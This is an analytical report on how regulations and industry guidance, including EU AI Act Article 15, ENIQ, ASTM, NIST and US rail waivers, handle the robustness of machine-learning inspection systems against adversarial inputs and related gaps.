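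The fifth paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their output by exploiting their vulnerabilities. The protection must include, "where appropriate", measures against inputs designed to make the model err, and the article names adversarial examples.

Printed patches and altered image files are both such inputs, but the article doesn't distinguish between them or prescribe a test for either. A supplier who had tested only altered files might argue that this was appropriate, and the wording doesn't settle whether it was. The supplier must declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but the article doesn't require it to declare how often a given attack succeeds. The article leaves methods of measurement to future benchmarks, which the Commission is supposed to encourage. *Robustness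 and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2024) also finds shortcomings in these provisions and looks for ways to connect the legal terms with machine-learning research.

The phrase "unauthorised third parties" describes a smuggler well, but it fits less well for some of the people who have most reason to deceive an inspection, such as a contractor authorised to take the photographs or an owner who wants to avoid a repair. A court might decide that permission to photograph a bridge doesn't include permission to deceive the model, but the text doesn't settle this.

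Article 15 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it less than a month before that date, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the new dates, which depend on how the Act classifies a system. The routes below are the likely ones for inspection, but individual products may be hard to classify.

| What the model is part of | How the requirements reach it | From when |
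|---|---|---|
| Safety of electricity supply or road traffic | AI Act directly (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety of a lift or pressure equipment that needs outside assessment | AI Act directly (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety of machinery | Machinery rules, which the Commission must extend | By 2 August 2028 |
| Safety of aircraft, or airport security equipment | Aviation rules, which must take the AI Act into account | When the Commission adopts new rules |

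Many inspection models may fall outside the high-risk class. The amended Act covers "safety components" and excludes systems used only for aspects of quality control unrelated to safety, but a system still counts if its failure would endanger health and safety. A model that checks door handles for scratches is therefore excluded. A model that checks brake parts for cracks seems to meet the safety condition, but its status is doubtful because it operates beside the production line and is not obviously a component of the brake.

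A supplier that put a type of system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that type without meeting the new requirements until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which own most bridges, have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The exemption gives suppliers a reason not to change a certified design, which is a problem if researchers later find an attack on it.

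### Aviation, nuclear plants and voluntary guidance

For aviation, the amended law works through the EU's existing safety rules, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) helps to prepare and enforce. When the Commission adopts new rules on learned safety components in aircraft, it must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account, including Article 15. A similar provision, which has applied since 27 July 2026, covers technical specifications for airport security equipment, potentially including baggage scanners. Taking requirements into account is a weaker duty than complying with them, and neither provision requires testing a system with altered objects.

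The engineering work behind such rules has concentrated on ordinary failures. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) draws on specialists from companies including Airbus, Renault and the French railway SNCF to explain why learned systems are hard to certify. Because a learned system's behaviour comes mostly from its data, a certifier has to judge whether the data represent the conditions of use. The paper lists this and robustness among seven main challenges, and leaves cybersecurity out of scope. That made a difficult subject manageable, but a deliberate attack involves data, robustness and security together, and a certifier who treats them separately could easily miss it.

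ENIQ, a European network of plant operators, inspection companies and qualification bodies, has guidance specifically on learned inspection for the nuclear industry. Under its *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026), qualification combines practical trials with a technical justification, which is a written case for why the method should work. The justification matters because nobody can build enough cracked reactor parts to rely on statistics alone. ENIQ (2025) explains how to make the process more or less strict to suit the situation.

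ENIQ's *Qualification of NDT Systems that Make Use of ML* (2021) applies this approach to machine learning and concludes that the process is mostly similar to qualifying traditional systems. That is sensible for natural defects, but it amounts to a demand for general robustness, because traditional qualification has no reason to consider an attacker who computes a pattern to fool the equipment. A technical justification could address such an attacker by explaining why they would have no access to the part, or why a printed pattern would not affect an ultrasonic signal. This argument would be more useful than testing another 29 specimens. ENIQ's recommended practices are guidance and are not legally binding.

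ASTM (2021) publishes a guide to software that helps people find defects in X-ray images of manufactured parts. The guide treats a miss as more serious than a false alarm, and covers only systems whose code and parameters stay fixed after qualification. This restriction is statistically justified because a test result for one version of a model doesn't carry over to the next. But it conflicts with the usual advice to retrain a model when someone finds a new attack. An owner who follows both the guide and this advice has to pay to requalify the system after each retraining, and may be tempted to delay it.

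In shipping, Lloyd's Register's *Guidance note for the use of machine learning and AI in NDE* similarly lists cybersecurity among the things to consider, along with data quality, validation and human oversight.

Champneys and colleagues raised the question of certifying monitoring systems for public structures in 2021. They expected public authorities to find the systems too complex to judge alone and to need guidance from researchers.

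In the United States, NIST published the latest edition of its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning in 2025. The taxonomy defines the kinds of attack, including those that use physical objects, and describes what is known about countermeasures. NIST is not a regulator, and the document does not require anyone to run tests. Its practical use is in contracts, where a buyer can use its terms to specify tests that both sides can check. A bridge owner who asks a supplier only for "robustness" may get tests with added noise, but could instead ask for white-box evasion tests with printed patterns on real specimens.

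### Automated track inspection in the United States

The American railway regulator has let automated equipment replace some human inspection of track. Federal rules require inspectors to examine busy track twice a week. In April 2025 the industry's association asked to cut this to twice a month and add monthly runs by automated equipment that measures the track's geometry, such as the rails' spacing and level. The Federal Railroad Administration (2025) agreed in part on 5 December. For five years, railways that meet its conditions may inspect by eye once a week if they also make an automated run at least once a month.

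In *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces New Temporary Waiver Program* (2025), the US Department of Transportation described the same decision as a way to "complement visual track inspections". That is true for a railway that keeps both weekly inspections, but one that uses the waiver fully replaces half of them with the machine.

The conditions require a qualified employee to review all the automated data and somebody to verify every defect on the track itself. The railway must act within 24 hours on an ordinary geometry defect, and immediately on one serious enough to lower the permitted speed by two or more classes. It must also report every derailment on the track concerned. The conditions do not include a test with altered objects, which would make little sense for equipment that measures distances instead of classifying pictures. Railways may add data from camera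 systems if they describe the systems to the regulator, but the decision sets no test for those either.

The regulator does forbid one kind of deception, which it treats as data manipulation. Lower speed limits allow rougher track, so a railway could impose a temporary limit before the measuring run, record fewer defects, and lift the limit afterwards without repairing anything. This requires no knowledge of the equipment, and the railway, which has a motive to do it, also runs the inspection.

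Another condition has a weakness that a learned system would make worse. A railway may do one visual inspection a week instead of two only while its automated runs find no more than two defects per 100 miles, and no more than 0.1 serious ones. The limit is meant to show that the track is in good condition, but it counts only the defects found. If a line has three defects per 100 miles, a railway whose equipment finds all of them must return to two inspections a week, while one whose equipment finds 60% records 1.8 and can continue with one. The regulator can run its own measuring vehicles over the same track and suspend the waiver if its inspectors' reports differ significantly from the railway's. A similar rule for learned crack detection would need the same independent check, because otherwise missing more cracks would make it easier to qualify for fewer inspections.

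A regulator also needs evidence to refuse automation. The rail regulator had turned down earlier requests, and a federal appeals court called its reasons for refusing the railway BNSF "arbitrary and capricious", according to *Automated Track Inspection Goes National*, an article by Aii, a group that supports the technology.

Norfolk Southern's line through Altoona, Pennsylvania, came under the waiver on 2 August 2026. Four trains derailed just west of the city that year, two of them after that date. The company told the Altoona Mirror (2026) that it had not reduced visual inspections in the region and used the automated runs only as a supplement, so the derailments are not evidence against the waiver. Using the machine this way, much like a second reader, is safer and lets the company compare what each method misses. But as the Federal Railroad Administration points out, data from a railway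 that keeps all its visual inspections can't show that fewer would be safe.

The track workers' union says that automated inspection can detect only 26% of track defects and that the other 74% need a person. The union has jobs to protect, and the figure probably depends on how it counts kinds of defect. But its argument doesn't depend on the exact number, because geometry equipment has zero probability of detecting anything it doesn't measure, however well it performs on tests of what it does measure. An amendment drafted in May 2026 for the House Transportation Committee (2026) would set a legal requirement based on whether an alternative method can detect every condition that federal rules treat as unsafe. Geometry measurement alone could not meet that requirement.
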